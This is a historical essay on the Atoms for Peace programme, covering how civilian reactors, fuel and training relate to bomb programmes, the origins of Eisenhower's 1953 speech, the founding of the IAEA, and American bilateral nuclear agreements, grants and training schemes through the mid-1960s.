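# Atoms for Peace and the spread of dual-use nuclear technology

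## What a bomb programme needs and what civilian help can supply

Atoms for Peace was an American policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight Eisenhower announced it to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, and over the next two decades the United States sent reactors, uranium fuel and training to dozens of countries, most of which had no nuclear industry. American allies and the Soviet Union soon ran export programmes too. The declared purposes were medicine, research and electricity. But nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and several recipients later built nuclear weapons or tried to. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much the help contributed to those efforts.

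Peaceful nuclear cooperation includes both university courses in reactor physics and plants for extracting plutonium. These are not equally useful to a government that wants a bomb; the difference is large, and how useful any form of help is depends on what the bomb programme lacks.

### The two routes to fissile material

A bomb programme is nearly always short of fissile material, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium in a form that can sustain a fast chain reaction. Neither occurs in nature ready for use, and there are two established ways to get them.

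One way to get fissile material for a bomb is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is hard because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in mass. Specialists call the product low-enriched below 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched from 20% upwards. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) gives the usual level as 3.5 to 5% for power-reactor fuel and 90% or more for weapons. It adds that a commercial plant built to make reactor fuel can be reconfigured to make uranium for weapons.

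The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it soon decays into plutonium, so every reactor fuelled with uranium makes some. The plutonium stays in the used fuel until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work must be done by remote control behind heavy shielding. A government taking this route needs a reprocessing plant as well as a reactor, because the reactor is of little military use on its own.

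The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first bombs, spent far more on making fissile material than on designing weapons. Brookings, in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, put total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium enrichment plants, took $1.19 billion of that and Hanford, the plutonium site, $390 million. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, cost $74 million. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that some 80% of the money went on plants for making fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein notes that physicists in many countries already understood chain reactions and the principle of enrichment before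 Hiroshima. They lacked the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering practice of the big plants, which the American government kept secret long after it had published the physics.

The wartime figures probably overstate the difficulty for a latecomer. The Americans were in a hurry and paid for several methods at once, and enrichment has since become cheaper and easier to hide. The physicist Scott Kemp has argued that a country with fairly modest technical skill could build gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that now do most of the world's enriching, without outside help. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) still called getting the material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries.

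The usual yardstick for how much nuclear material is enough for a bomb comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear uses and to apply safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the amount at which it considers that the possibility of a bomb can no longer be excluded. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. These are planning figures, as George Moore explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), though people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a weapon. Moore adds that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Halving the IAEA's figure would mean inspecting about twice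 as often, which its members would have to pay for. The quantities are useful for comparing one reactor with another, which is how they are used here.

### What different reactors offer

A research reactor is a small reactor that supplies neutrons for science, training and medical isotope production. A power reactor generates electricity. The IAEA counts over 50 countries that operate research reactors and 30 that have nuclear power plants. In the table, the research-reactor figures come from Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues (2014), in *A Win-Win Solution For Iran's Arak Reactor*, and the power-reactor figure comes from Lovins (1980), in *Nuclear weapons and power-reactor plutonium*.

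| Reactor | Fuel | Plutonium made per year | In units of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water research reactor, 20 megawatts of heat | Uranium enriched to just under 20% | 0.7 kg | Less than one tenth |
| Heavy-water research reactor, 50 megawatts of heat | Natural uranium | 10–13 kg | About 1¼ to 1⅔ |
| Light-water power reactor, 1,000 megawatts of electricity | Low-enriched uranium | 210–240 kg | 26 to 30 |

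Light water is ordinary water. A research reactor of the first kind would need more than eleven years to make 8 kg of plutonium, and many of those in use are smaller. The reactor the United States gave Iran under Atoms for Peace runs at 5 megawatts. In *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996), the IAEA safeguards officials Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm cite studies showing that no research reactor below about 25 megawatts can produce 8 kg in a year, even if the operator secretly puts extra uranium in or around the core. Only about ten of the research reactors then under safeguards were larger.

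A small reactor is therefore close to worthless as a source of plutonium, but some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which is already weapon material when it arrives. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn unused highly enriched fuel into weapon components in weeks, whereas plutonium in used fuel would take one to three months. In 1996 about 20 research reactors under safeguards were using more than one significant quantity of such directly usable material. PNNL (2016), an American government laboratory, refers to misuse and diversion at small reactors in half a dozen countries, much of it discovered long after the event, and notes that the IAEA visits some reactors under 25 megawatts less than once a year.

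Specialists worry most about heavy-water research reactors. Heavy water is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium. An owner with uranium deposits can therefore avoid relying on foreign enriched fuel and accepting the supplier's conditions. Natural uranium fuel also produces plutonium well. It holds about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with about four in fuel enriched to just under 20%, so nearly all the spare neutrons go into making plutonium.

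Algeria's Es-Salam reactor shows how much a reactor's plutonium output depends on its power and fuel. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there and estimated that, running at 50 megawatts on natural uranium, it could make 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year. China replied that the design power was 15 megawatts and the fuel would be enriched to 3%. American analysts estimated that under those conditions it would make slightly under 1 kg a year. Algeria accepted safeguards, and the dispute ended. Ahmad and colleagues record that Israel, India and Pakistan all make their weapons plutonium in reactors of this basic type, and that India began with one of Canadian design.

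Power reactors make far more plutonium than either because they are so big, although the heavy-water reactor in the table produces roughly three times as much per unit of heat. A government that wanted to use this plutonium for weapons would still have to build a reprocessing plant, and would put at risk an expensive reactor that in most countries depends on imported fuel. The plutonium in fully used power-reactor fuel also has a mix of isotopes less favourable for weapons. Defenders of the industry have stressed this last point, perhaps too much. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls it misleading and wants every mixture safeguarded.

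### How civilian help reaches a weapons programme

A supplier can provide trained people, reactors, fuel, heavy water and reprocessing know-how. Intentionally or not, it also gives the recipient a respectable reason for having them. Such help can end up in a weapons programme in four ways, and a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

The simplest way to use civilian nuclear help for a bomb is direct diversion. A government takes civilian material, such as fresh highly enriched fuel or plutonium from used fuel, and puts it to military use, either all at once or in amounts so small that inspectors might mistake them for measurement error. A government can also secretly make plutonium in an inspected reactor by irradiating undeclared uranium, which the IAEA calls misuse. Safeguards are designed to detect both, and a state that tries either breaks a specific promise and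 risks early discovery.

A country that has operated an imported reactor for some years has the drawings, knows which parts fail, and may be able to build a second reactor itself, even a larger one. If safeguards cover only the imported reactor, they don't apply to the copy. A copy of a heavy-water reactor still needs heavy water, which is difficult to make, so a supplier who sells it separately may be helping the buyer more than it realises.

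Civilian programmes also train physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers. According to Wellerstein, the practical knowledge of such people was what the American government tried hardest to keep to itself after 1945. Inspectors cannot account for trained people as they can for material, and a supplier cannot take the training back. But the training is only loosely connected to weapons work. Someone who can run a 5-megawatt pool reactor still has more to learn before running a reprocessing plant, and a determined government can train people by other means. Training would probably shorten a weapons programme that a government had already decided on, but whether it also makes that decision more likely is a harder question.

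The fourth way is political cover, and reprocessing is the best example. *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2015) recounts that reprocessing began as weapons work in the United States during the Second World War and acquired a civilian purpose only afterwards. The American nuclear authorities and others expected cheap uranium to run out, so they promoted "breeder" reactors, which would make more plutonium than they consumed but would need separated plutonium to start. Breeders never became competitive. But while people believed in them, a government could buy or build a reprocessing plant, the most sensitive kind of nuclear facility, and justify it with the same civilian purpose that its suppliers had promoted.

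The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970, gave such reasons a legal basis. All members except the five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, and all members keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), sets out the usual view that this right lets a government deny any military intention while it collects what it needs for a weapon. He adds the worry that a civilian nuclear establishment may lobby for a weapons programme to enlarge its own budget.

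Miller thinks the usual view is overstated. An announced power programme gives foreign intelligence services buildings to photograph and purchases to trace, and it usually brings inspectors. It also gives the government something to lose, since sanctions can cut off its fuel. By this argument, a state that wants a bomb does better to skip the power station and work in secret. The argument has force, but it applies better to power reactors that use imported fuel than to a heavy-water research reactor that uses domestic uranium. A state can also open some sites to inspectors while hiding weapons work nearby. After the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), it emerged that Iraq had run a large covert weapons programme, partly near research sites that the IAEA was inspecting.

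### The position in 1953

When Eisenhower spoke, there was no IAEA, no NPT and no international inspection. The United States instead had a secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made fissile material a government monopoly and banned its export. The Act restricted all data on making weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power, so a design for a civilian power station was as secret as much of the weapons work. It shut out even Britain, a junior partner in the Manhattan Project.

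A committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had proposed something more ambitious in March of the same year, 1946. It reported that bombs and civilian nuclear energy rested on "the same industry and same technology", and concluded that inspecting national programmes would not be enough and that an international authority should itself own or manage the dangerous parts. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took a modified version to the United Nations in June, with a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union responded within days with a plan under which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and settle the controls later. This would have ended the American monopoly before inspections began, whereas the Baruch Plan would have preserved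 it while the Soviet Union was being inspected. The talks failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure overdetermined, given the two governments' mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world.

Secrecy also failed to stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952, which made three nuclear-armed states. The 1946 Act forbade the exchange of information even on industrial uses of nuclear energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Baruch talks had produced none, so Eisenhower was offering the world technology that his government could not lawfully share until Congress rewrote the Act in 1954.

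## Why Eisenhower made the offer in 1953

For most of 1953, Eisenhower's staff were drafting a speech to tell Americans how dangerous the nuclear arms race had become. Their drafts contained no offer to other countries. The proposal to share nuclear material came only in the autumn, largely because every draft without it was too grim for the President to deliver.

### The panel report and Operation Candor

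In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a panel of consultants, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, to rethink American disarmament policy because talks at the United Nations were making no progress. The government received the panel's report in January 1953, as Eisenhower took office. The panel saw no real prospect of an agreement with Moscow, according to Hewlett and Holl in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the official history of the agency that ran the American nuclear programme. Both stockpiles were growing so fast that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have enough weapons to destroy American society within five or ten years, even if the United States had more. Few people understood this, even in the government. The panel therefore called for "a policy of candor toward the American people", which would include publishing the number of weapons. It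 thought the public was too complacent and saw little risk of hysteria.

In 1953, Washington worried far more about a Soviet stockpile big enough to cripple the United States than about the spread of bombs to other countries. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, quotes the panel's estimates of how many bombs that would take. The Soviet Union might need 15,000 to wreck the American economy beyond recovery if everything went well for the defence, but 600 might be enough, and it could have that many within a few years. The panel put the number the United States would need for a knockout attack on the Soviet Union "well into four figures".

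Eisenhower admired the report and took it to the National Security Council in February. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, objected that candour would frighten people. Eisenhower was torn, because he also valued secrecy to keep the Russians off balance. On 16 April, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records, he told a meeting of newspaper editors that easing tension could lead to smaller armaments, but he gave few details. At a meeting in May, he asked for a draft speech on the arms race and decided that officials should never mention thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs) in public. The United States had tested its first thermonuclear device the previous November, and the device alarmed him more than anything else.

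C. D. Jackson, a magazine executive who advised the President on psychological warfare, was responsible for drafting the speech. The project was called Operation Candor, and by September it had grown to include seven television programmes, but the speech was no closer to being finished. Every approach Jackson tried ended up describing mass death without offering any hope. The television series collapsed that month after the press heard of it and officials began contradicting one another in public about the Soviet threat.

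Lewis Strauss, a former banker who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953, helped design Atoms for Peace despite his suspicion of nuclear sharing. He had been working quietly against Operation Candor because he feared it would help Soviet weapon designers. In 1949 he had opposed sending a radioactive iron isotope to Norway for research, and in July 1953 he held up the release of unclassified accelerator drawings to European physicists.

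### The Soviet test and the fuel bank

On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon of about 400 kilotons. *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (Sokolski, 2024) puts its power at roughly 25 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. American newspapers called it a hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Holl say it was not a true one, although thermonuclear reactions produced part of its energy. Most people in Washington assumed the Soviets had a usable hydrogen weapon, though Hewlett and Holl say the Commission had no firm evidence of one.

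While on holiday in Colorado that month, Eisenhower had the idea that the two countries could each give the United Nations, "for peaceful uses, X Kilograms of fissionable material". On 10 September he asked Robert Cutler, his national security adviser, to put the idea to Strauss and Jackson. A week later Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, replied that it deserved study but was not yet practical, because the Americans knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. He could not at first see what good it would do while both sides kept large amounts in weapons.

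Strauss then wrote his own plan. He assumed that any agreement with Moscow "would be presently unenforceable by any known means", so the proposal had to be "clearly and unequivocally advantageous" to the United States and benefit it even if the Soviet Union refused. All uranium and thorium mines would close for ten years. Each country would shut all but one of its plutonium-producing reactors, keeping that one to make research isotopes, and each nuclear power would deliver a fixed amount of fissile material every month to a "World Atomic Power Administration". Strauss suggested storing the material as a very dilute solution in underground tanks in a remote place such as Ascension Island, to keep it safe from seizure. According to NuclearPolicy101, a thief would have needed a supertanker's load to make one bomb. Strauss expected the plan to win over small neutral countries and to have "the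 enthusiastic support of plain people".

Jackson now had the hopeful ending he had lacked. From late October he combined it with the grim figures from the Candor drafts and a State Department survey of the world's trouble spots. Wilson and his deputy, Roger Kyes, attacked the fifth draft at the end of November. Eisenhower went through the sixth on the morning of 3 December, five days before the speech. The same morning he ordered "a blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information, because a former congressional aide had accused the physicist of being a Soviet agent. The order cut Oppenheimer off from the project his own panel had started.

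The President then flew to Bermuda to meet the British and French prime ministers, who had not been told of the plan. Strauss explained the pool of material to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Cherwell thought it would be hard to establish but agreed to support it, and Churchill asked only for minor changes to the text. Strauss's record of a private meeting on 5 December, *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons, Nuclear Cooperation* (1953), shows Churchill also pressing Eisenhower to restore the close nuclear cooperation between their countries that the American secrecy law of 1946 had cut off. On 8 December Eisenhower flew straight to New York, editing the text line by line while his staff ran off copies in the luggage compartment.

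### What Eisenhower proposed

The opening of the speech kept some of the original candour. In the address, published in one version as *Speech Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He also mentioned hydrogen weapons, despite his own rule against doing so.

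Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved" should "begin now and continue to make joint contributions" of natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. Private talks would settle how much each should give, and he conceded that the early contributions would be small. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for use in medicine and agriculture, and above all to generate electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower presented it as a virtue of the scheme that no government would have to admit inspectors to its weapons plants, since demands for inspection had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946.

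Eisenhower's offer kept very little of Strauss's plan. The mines and military reactors would keep running, and the storage tanks were dropped, which was probably the more important change. Strauss wanted to lock the material away where no one could use it, whereas Eisenhower wanted to send it to reactors around the world, where some of it would make plutonium.

### Whether the pool could have reduced the Soviet threat

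The disarmament case for the pool was that the United States had far more fissile material, so equal contributions would take a much larger share of the Soviet stock. Official American figures, declassified much later, put the US arsenal at about 1,170 warheads in 1953, and the usual estimate for the Soviet Union is about 120. If each side had given up enough material for 60 bombs, the Soviet Union would have lost half its stock and the United States about 5%. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position. He and his staff called the idea "Baruch by the backdoor".

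The calculation leaves out production. On the same estimates, the Soviet Union added about 70 weapons in 1953, so the pool would have had to absorb that much material every year just to stop the Soviet stockpile from growing. Nobody was proposing contributions on that scale. Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, wrote in a secret memorandum, *Atomic Control Plan* (Bowie 1953), that governments could set up such a pool without stopping or inspecting any production, and that the contributions might well be a very small part of what each country had. Strauss had also warned that the pool would not delay the danger for long once Soviet scientists had mastered hydrogen bombs, which need much less fissile material for a given explosive power.

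It is also hard to see why Moscow would have agreed. By the panel's estimates, neither country could yet deliver a knockout blow, since the American stockpile had only just passed a thousand and the Soviet one was well short of 600. Equal contributions would have set the Soviet Union back much further than the United States, which made the plan attractive in Washington but gave Moscow good reason to refuse it.

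### Rival readings of the motive

Hewlett and Holl think Eisenhower meant the offer as arms control, and trace the idea back to November 1952, when an official briefed him as President-elect on the first hydrogen test. Eisenhower told the official that the country had no need "to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". At the same meeting he asked about reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium for bombs. The Eisenhower Presidential Library likewise says he felt a moral duty to warn the world. Later testimony gives this view some support. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, told Congress that a main attraction of the programme was that it would help to keep the Soviet Union from a stockpile big enough for "a completely devastating attack". The administration was evidently still using the disarmament argument after the propaganda value of the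 speech had faded, though it had in mind arms control that favoured the United States.

In *Candor And Korea*, the historian Ira Chernus interprets the administration's actions in the same months as psychological warfare, aimed first at the American public. In the Candor files, he finds that Jackson hoped to adjust opinion to "an enduring condition of national emergency", and that Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, praised the project as "fiber-toughening for the long pull". A National Security Council committee wanted the public to learn that the atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons". Chernus adds that the administration had already decided against any serious disarmament initiative. Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), also treats Atoms for Peace as a propaganda campaign.

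The quotations are damaging, but nearly all of them date from before September, when the pool had not yet been conceived. They are therefore better evidence about Candor than about the offer. Chernus's strongest evidence about the offer itself is Strauss's requirement that the plan benefit the United States even if the Soviet Union rejected it. A government that expects a refusal and still wants to make the proposal is thinking mainly about how the audience will see it.

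A harsher version is that the speech was cover for the military build-up. Song (2023), in *‘Atoms for Peace’ Was Never All That Peaceful*, argues that the White House designed it to win support for a larger arsenal, and quotes a Pentagon official who predicted in 1953 that people would accept the bomb "far more readily" if they also saw atomic energy put to constructive use. The timing fits, because in the autumn of 1953 the administration was adopting the New Look, a policy that, according to the official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986), emphasised atomic striking power at the expense of conventional forces. But the heads of the Pentagon were the draft's fiercest critics, which would be odd if it had been written for their benefit. And although the speech may have made the arsenal easier for the public to accept, the build-up was already well under way and didn't depend on it.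 The Atomic Energy Commission's budget had risen from $1.6 billion to $4.1 billion in the last year for which Truman was responsible.

Commercial motives were present in 1953, but they are hard to connect with the speech, because the surviving accounts of its drafting are about bombs and public opinion and hardly mention exports. American manufacturers and utilities were complaining that the government's monopoly kept them out of nuclear power. Gordon Dean, Strauss's predecessor, asked at his last press conference for a change in the law so that the Commission could tell industry more and deal more flexibly with other countries.

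Trade and rivalry with other suppliers probably explain the speed with which the Americans signed agreements from 1955 better than they explain Eisenhower's 1953 offer. *Atoms for Peace* (2014), an article in the history-of-science magazine *Distillations*, calls the programme a kind of pre-emptive strike, made before the Soviet Union could launch something similar. Britain was building its first nuclear power station, and Canada had been running a large heavy-water reactor since 1947, so the United States could not expect to remain the only possible supplier. But the most important rival offers, including Canada's offer of a research reactor to India, came in 1955 or later.

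On this evidence, the offer began as a way to rescue a speech, and its drafters kept it because it served several purposes. Eisenhower seems to have believed in it more than his advisers did. Eisenhower's (1953) memorandum to Jackson shows that on 31 December he was ready to start immediately on the next steps Jackson had recommended, provided that Dulles and Strauss agreed.

### The objection about plutonium

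Most of the early doubts concerned the Soviet stockpile. Strauss thought the contributions would never be large enough to matter, and Sokolski reports that Oppenheimer dismissed the link with disarmament as sentimental and illusory. Bowie asked what would happen to the material after the agency had distributed it. He thought research and medicine would need too little to pose a serious military risk, but widespread use of power stations would leave large quantities of fissile material in many countries. He listed some things that might limit the danger: the cost of reactors, the difficulty of removing and processing the fuel, and countries' reluctance to give up electricity they relied on.

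Soviet officials raised the same problem in private talks in 1954. They asked how the United States expected to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by sharing reactors and fuel that would produce more plutonium. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, put the objection to Dulles. The objection was correct, and Bowie's memorandum shows that Americans had seen the difficulty before Molotov raised it. It was also convenient for the Soviet government, which had its own reasons to dislike the pool and was soon exporting reactors too.

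Bowie's staff recommended that the new agency run multinational fuel centres, so that developing countries would not need to enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. The plan would have dealt with the most dangerous part of the problem, but it was never carried out. It would have required an agency that did not yet exist to operate plants that only four countries knew how to build.

### The agency of 1957

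The Americans made one more attempt in 1956, while governments were negotiating the agency's founding statute. Their negotiator, James Wadsworth, proposed that any country receiving the agency's help with a power reactor should hand over its used fuel, and the plutonium in it, to the agency for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. NuclearPolicy101 offers several explanations for this decision. Eisenhower did not want to lose the agency, which he hoped might one day monitor a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. He also doubted that nuclear power would be economical for a decade or more, so there seemed to be plenty of time. Above all, the administration was still worried about a Soviet knockout blow, a risk that did not depend on a few kilograms of plutonium in a third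 country.

The statute took effect in July 1957. It gave the agency the right to inspect projects it assisted and to demand any plutonium beyond what a country needed for its civilian work. Wadsworth had asked for much more. Congress learned at hearings in 1957 and 1958 that even strict inspection could leave as much as 10% of nuclear fuel production unaccounted for, and that inspectors would probably discover a diversion only after it had happened.

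The agency's statute kept Eisenhower's bank as an option by allowing members to contribute as much fissile material as they saw fit. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. By the agency's later measure of 25 kg per bomb, the American offer was enough for 200 bombs and the Soviet offer for two, so the plan to drain the Soviet stockpile had failed. The joint contributions proposed in the 1953 speech never took place. Countries that wanted reactor fuel usually got it directly from the United States, which preferred to choose its customers and set the terms. Some sixty years later the agency opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, but as a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supplies fail.

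## Reactors, fuel and training sent abroad, 1955–1970

The joint stockpile of 1953 depended on Moscow's cooperation, but the United States could also share nuclear technology with other countries individually. It began doing so two years before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed. In August 1954 Congress replaced the secrecy law of 1946 with a new Atomic Energy Act, which allowed private companies to build reactors and the government to send nuclear material and information abroad under certain conditions.

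### The 1954 Act and the standard agreement

Section 123 of the Act, reprinted in *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation* (1957), set the conditions for major exports. The United States and the recipient country first had to conclude an "agreement for cooperation", often called a 123 agreement. The recipient had to promise to keep the agreed safeguards, to use no material it received for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and to pass nothing on without permission. The President then had to declare in writing that the agreement would promote American security and not put it at unreasonable risk. Finally, the text had to spend thirty days before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy while Congress was in session, though Congress did not have to vote on it.

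Turkey signed the first Atoms for Peace cooperation agreement with the United States on 10 June 1955. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley, 2024) records 21 agreements signed by the United States in the nine weeks from that date. Japan's agreement in November brought the year's total to 22. By early 1957 American officials had negotiated 43. The number later fell as some of the first agreements expired and several West European governments began dealing with Washington through Euratom, the European nuclear community. At the end of 1974 the United States had agreements in force with 29 countries, Euratom and the IAEA.

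Washington could work quickly because most of the early agreements followed one pattern. The 1955 *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* with Israel, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, is typical. The Atomic Energy Commission would lease fuel for research reactors containing up to 6 kg of uranium-235 at any one time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%. The Commission could add a little more to keep a reactor running while used fuel was cooling or in transit. Turkey's limit was also 6 kg, and Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* notes that the fuel would come out of 100 kg set aside for the whole programme.

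Leasing gave the United States a good deal of control. The recipient had to return used fuel in the form in which it left the reactor, so it could not lawfully extract the plutonium. When the agreement ended, after five years unless both sides renewed it, the recipient also had to return all the remaining fuel at its own expense. For research reactors, bilateral contracts already gave the United States much of what its negotiator failed to win for the IAEA in 1956.

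The checks were weaker. The recipient kept its own records of the power at which the reactor ran and how much fuel it used, and reported once a year. American officials could ask to see the fuel and watch the reactor "from time to time". The agreement gave them no right to inspect anything else in the country. Its ban on military use covered only the material and equipment that the United States transferred, so it would not have applied to a locally built copy of the reactor.

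In April 1957 the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission told the National Security Council that American officials had not yet used their limited rights to inspect, because no country had received much enriched fuel (*Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2*, 1957). The two agencies also noted that the Council had told them to prevent the diversion only of material that the United States supplied. They thought the new material that foreign reactors would make from it was at least as important.

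The United States later transferred much of the inspection work to the IAEA. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted in 1965 that six countries had amended their agreements in 1964 to allow this. Keeley lists the three-way safeguards agreements that followed, including those with Taiwan, Thailand, Greece and Portugal. The inspections still covered only what the United States had supplied.

### Reactors and money

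Signing an agreement did not in itself provide a country with a reactor, and in the 1957 progress report officials admitted that the programme's first phase had been "political rather than technical". By then 12 countries had ordered 16 research reactors from six American manufacturers, and West Germany had ordered the most. The officials were also pleased with a nuclear trade magazine's poll in eleven countries, in which three quarters of respondents named the United States as the leader in peaceful nuclear energy, against 13% for Britain and 10% for the Soviet Union.

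From 1956 the American government helped other countries pay for reactors. *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counts about $9 million in reactor grants to 26 countries before the scheme ended in 1962. Each grant covered half the cost of the project or $350,000, whichever was less, and nearly every recipient got the full $350,000. Brazil, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain received the first grants, and seven more countries received theirs in the spring of 1958. A further $2.7 million bought laboratory equipment for 19 countries.

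The cap mattered because reactors varied widely in price. *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a 1954 Atomic Energy Commission staff paper, put a 1-megawatt pool reactor cooled by ordinary water at about $500,000 and a heavy-water reactor of the same power at about $2 million, excluding buildings and fuel. At those prices, a grant could pay for half of the pool reactor but only about a sixth of the heavy-water one. The rule therefore favoured, intentionally or not, the type that makes hardly any plutonium. Of the 26 reactors, 22 ran at 5 megawatts or less, including those in Pakistan, Iran and Israel. The four larger ones went to Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and Japan. Only the Swedish and Belgian reactors reached the 25 megawatts or so that a research reactor needs to make 8 kg of plutonium in a year.

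Power stations cost far more. Between 1958 and 1974 the Export-Import Bank, a government bank that finances American exports, authorised $2.1 billion in loans for 42 foreign nuclear power projects. This was more than 200 times the total of the reactor grants. American aid officials financed only one power station, at Tarapur in India, with a loan of $72 million.

Power reactors also needed much more fuel than the 100 kg of uranium-235 that the government had first set aside. In February 1956 Eisenhower made 20,000 kg available for use abroad, and in July 1957 he raised the total to 50,000 kg. The Commission also cut its price for uranium-235 in 20% enriched uranium, from $25 a gram in August 1955 to about $16 fifteen months later. It offered to buy the plutonium that foreign reactors made from American fuel, at $12 a gram, and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The offer would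 have given reactor owners less reason to keep the plutonium.

### Students and visiting scientists

The Commission opened the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering at Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago, on 14 March 1955, before any country had signed an agreement. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the first class had 40 students from 20 countries. They studied reactor design and operation, the chemistry and metallurgy of reactor materials, and the handling of irradiated materials. The Commission encouraged governments to send small groups whose members would specialise in different subjects, so that each group could take home knowledge of the whole field.

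A more advanced institute replaced the school in 1960. The Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee ran a separate twelve-month course that trained engineering or science graduates as nuclear engineers. The figures below come from a second audit, GAO's *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979).

| Programme | Years | Foreign participants | Countries | Largest groups |
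|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne International School | 1955–60 | 413 | 44 | Italy 35, Spain 34, Japan 30 |
| Argonne International Institute | 1960–65 | 256 | 29 | Japan 75, India 50, Brazil 21 |
| Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology | 1959–65 | 115 | 26 | Japan 16, Pakistan 12, Italy 11 |
| Research at the Commission's laboratories | 1955–77 | 13,456 | Over 80 | Britain 1,568, India 1,367, West Germany 1,098 |

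The three best-known schools trained fewer than 800 foreigners in ten years. Shorter courses reached more people. *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering* describes a four-week course at Oak Ridge on the use of radioactive isotopes. The course reserved 30% of its places for foreigners and had taught about 300 of them, from 46 countries. A centre in Puerto Rico trained some 700 more, mostly for Latin America. Visiting researchers outnumbered all these students many times over, and they learned by working beside American scientists on equipment that few other countries had.

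Most of this work had little connection with bombs, and much of the laboratories' research was not nuclear at all, but a small part was more sensitive. The Argonne courses covered the processing of irradiated materials, which includes reprocessing, and the Oak Ridge course also covered enrichment methods. GAO estimated that a few hundred foreigners were taught something about these subjects. By 1977, 17 of the researchers at Argonne had worked on reprocessing or enrichment. Oak Ridge listed 44 more, from 17 countries, who had worked on the plutonium fuel cycle or had probably seen documents about it.

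The agreements for cooperation did not control this training. A country did not need one for its citizens to study in the United States, and after 1970 it did not need to join the NPT either. A government that leased 6 kg of uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons, but it did not have to make a comparable promise about what its engineers had learned. The Commission closed the schools in 1965 because universities offered similar courses and it did not want to compete with them. The risk that training might help weapons programmes played no part in the decision.

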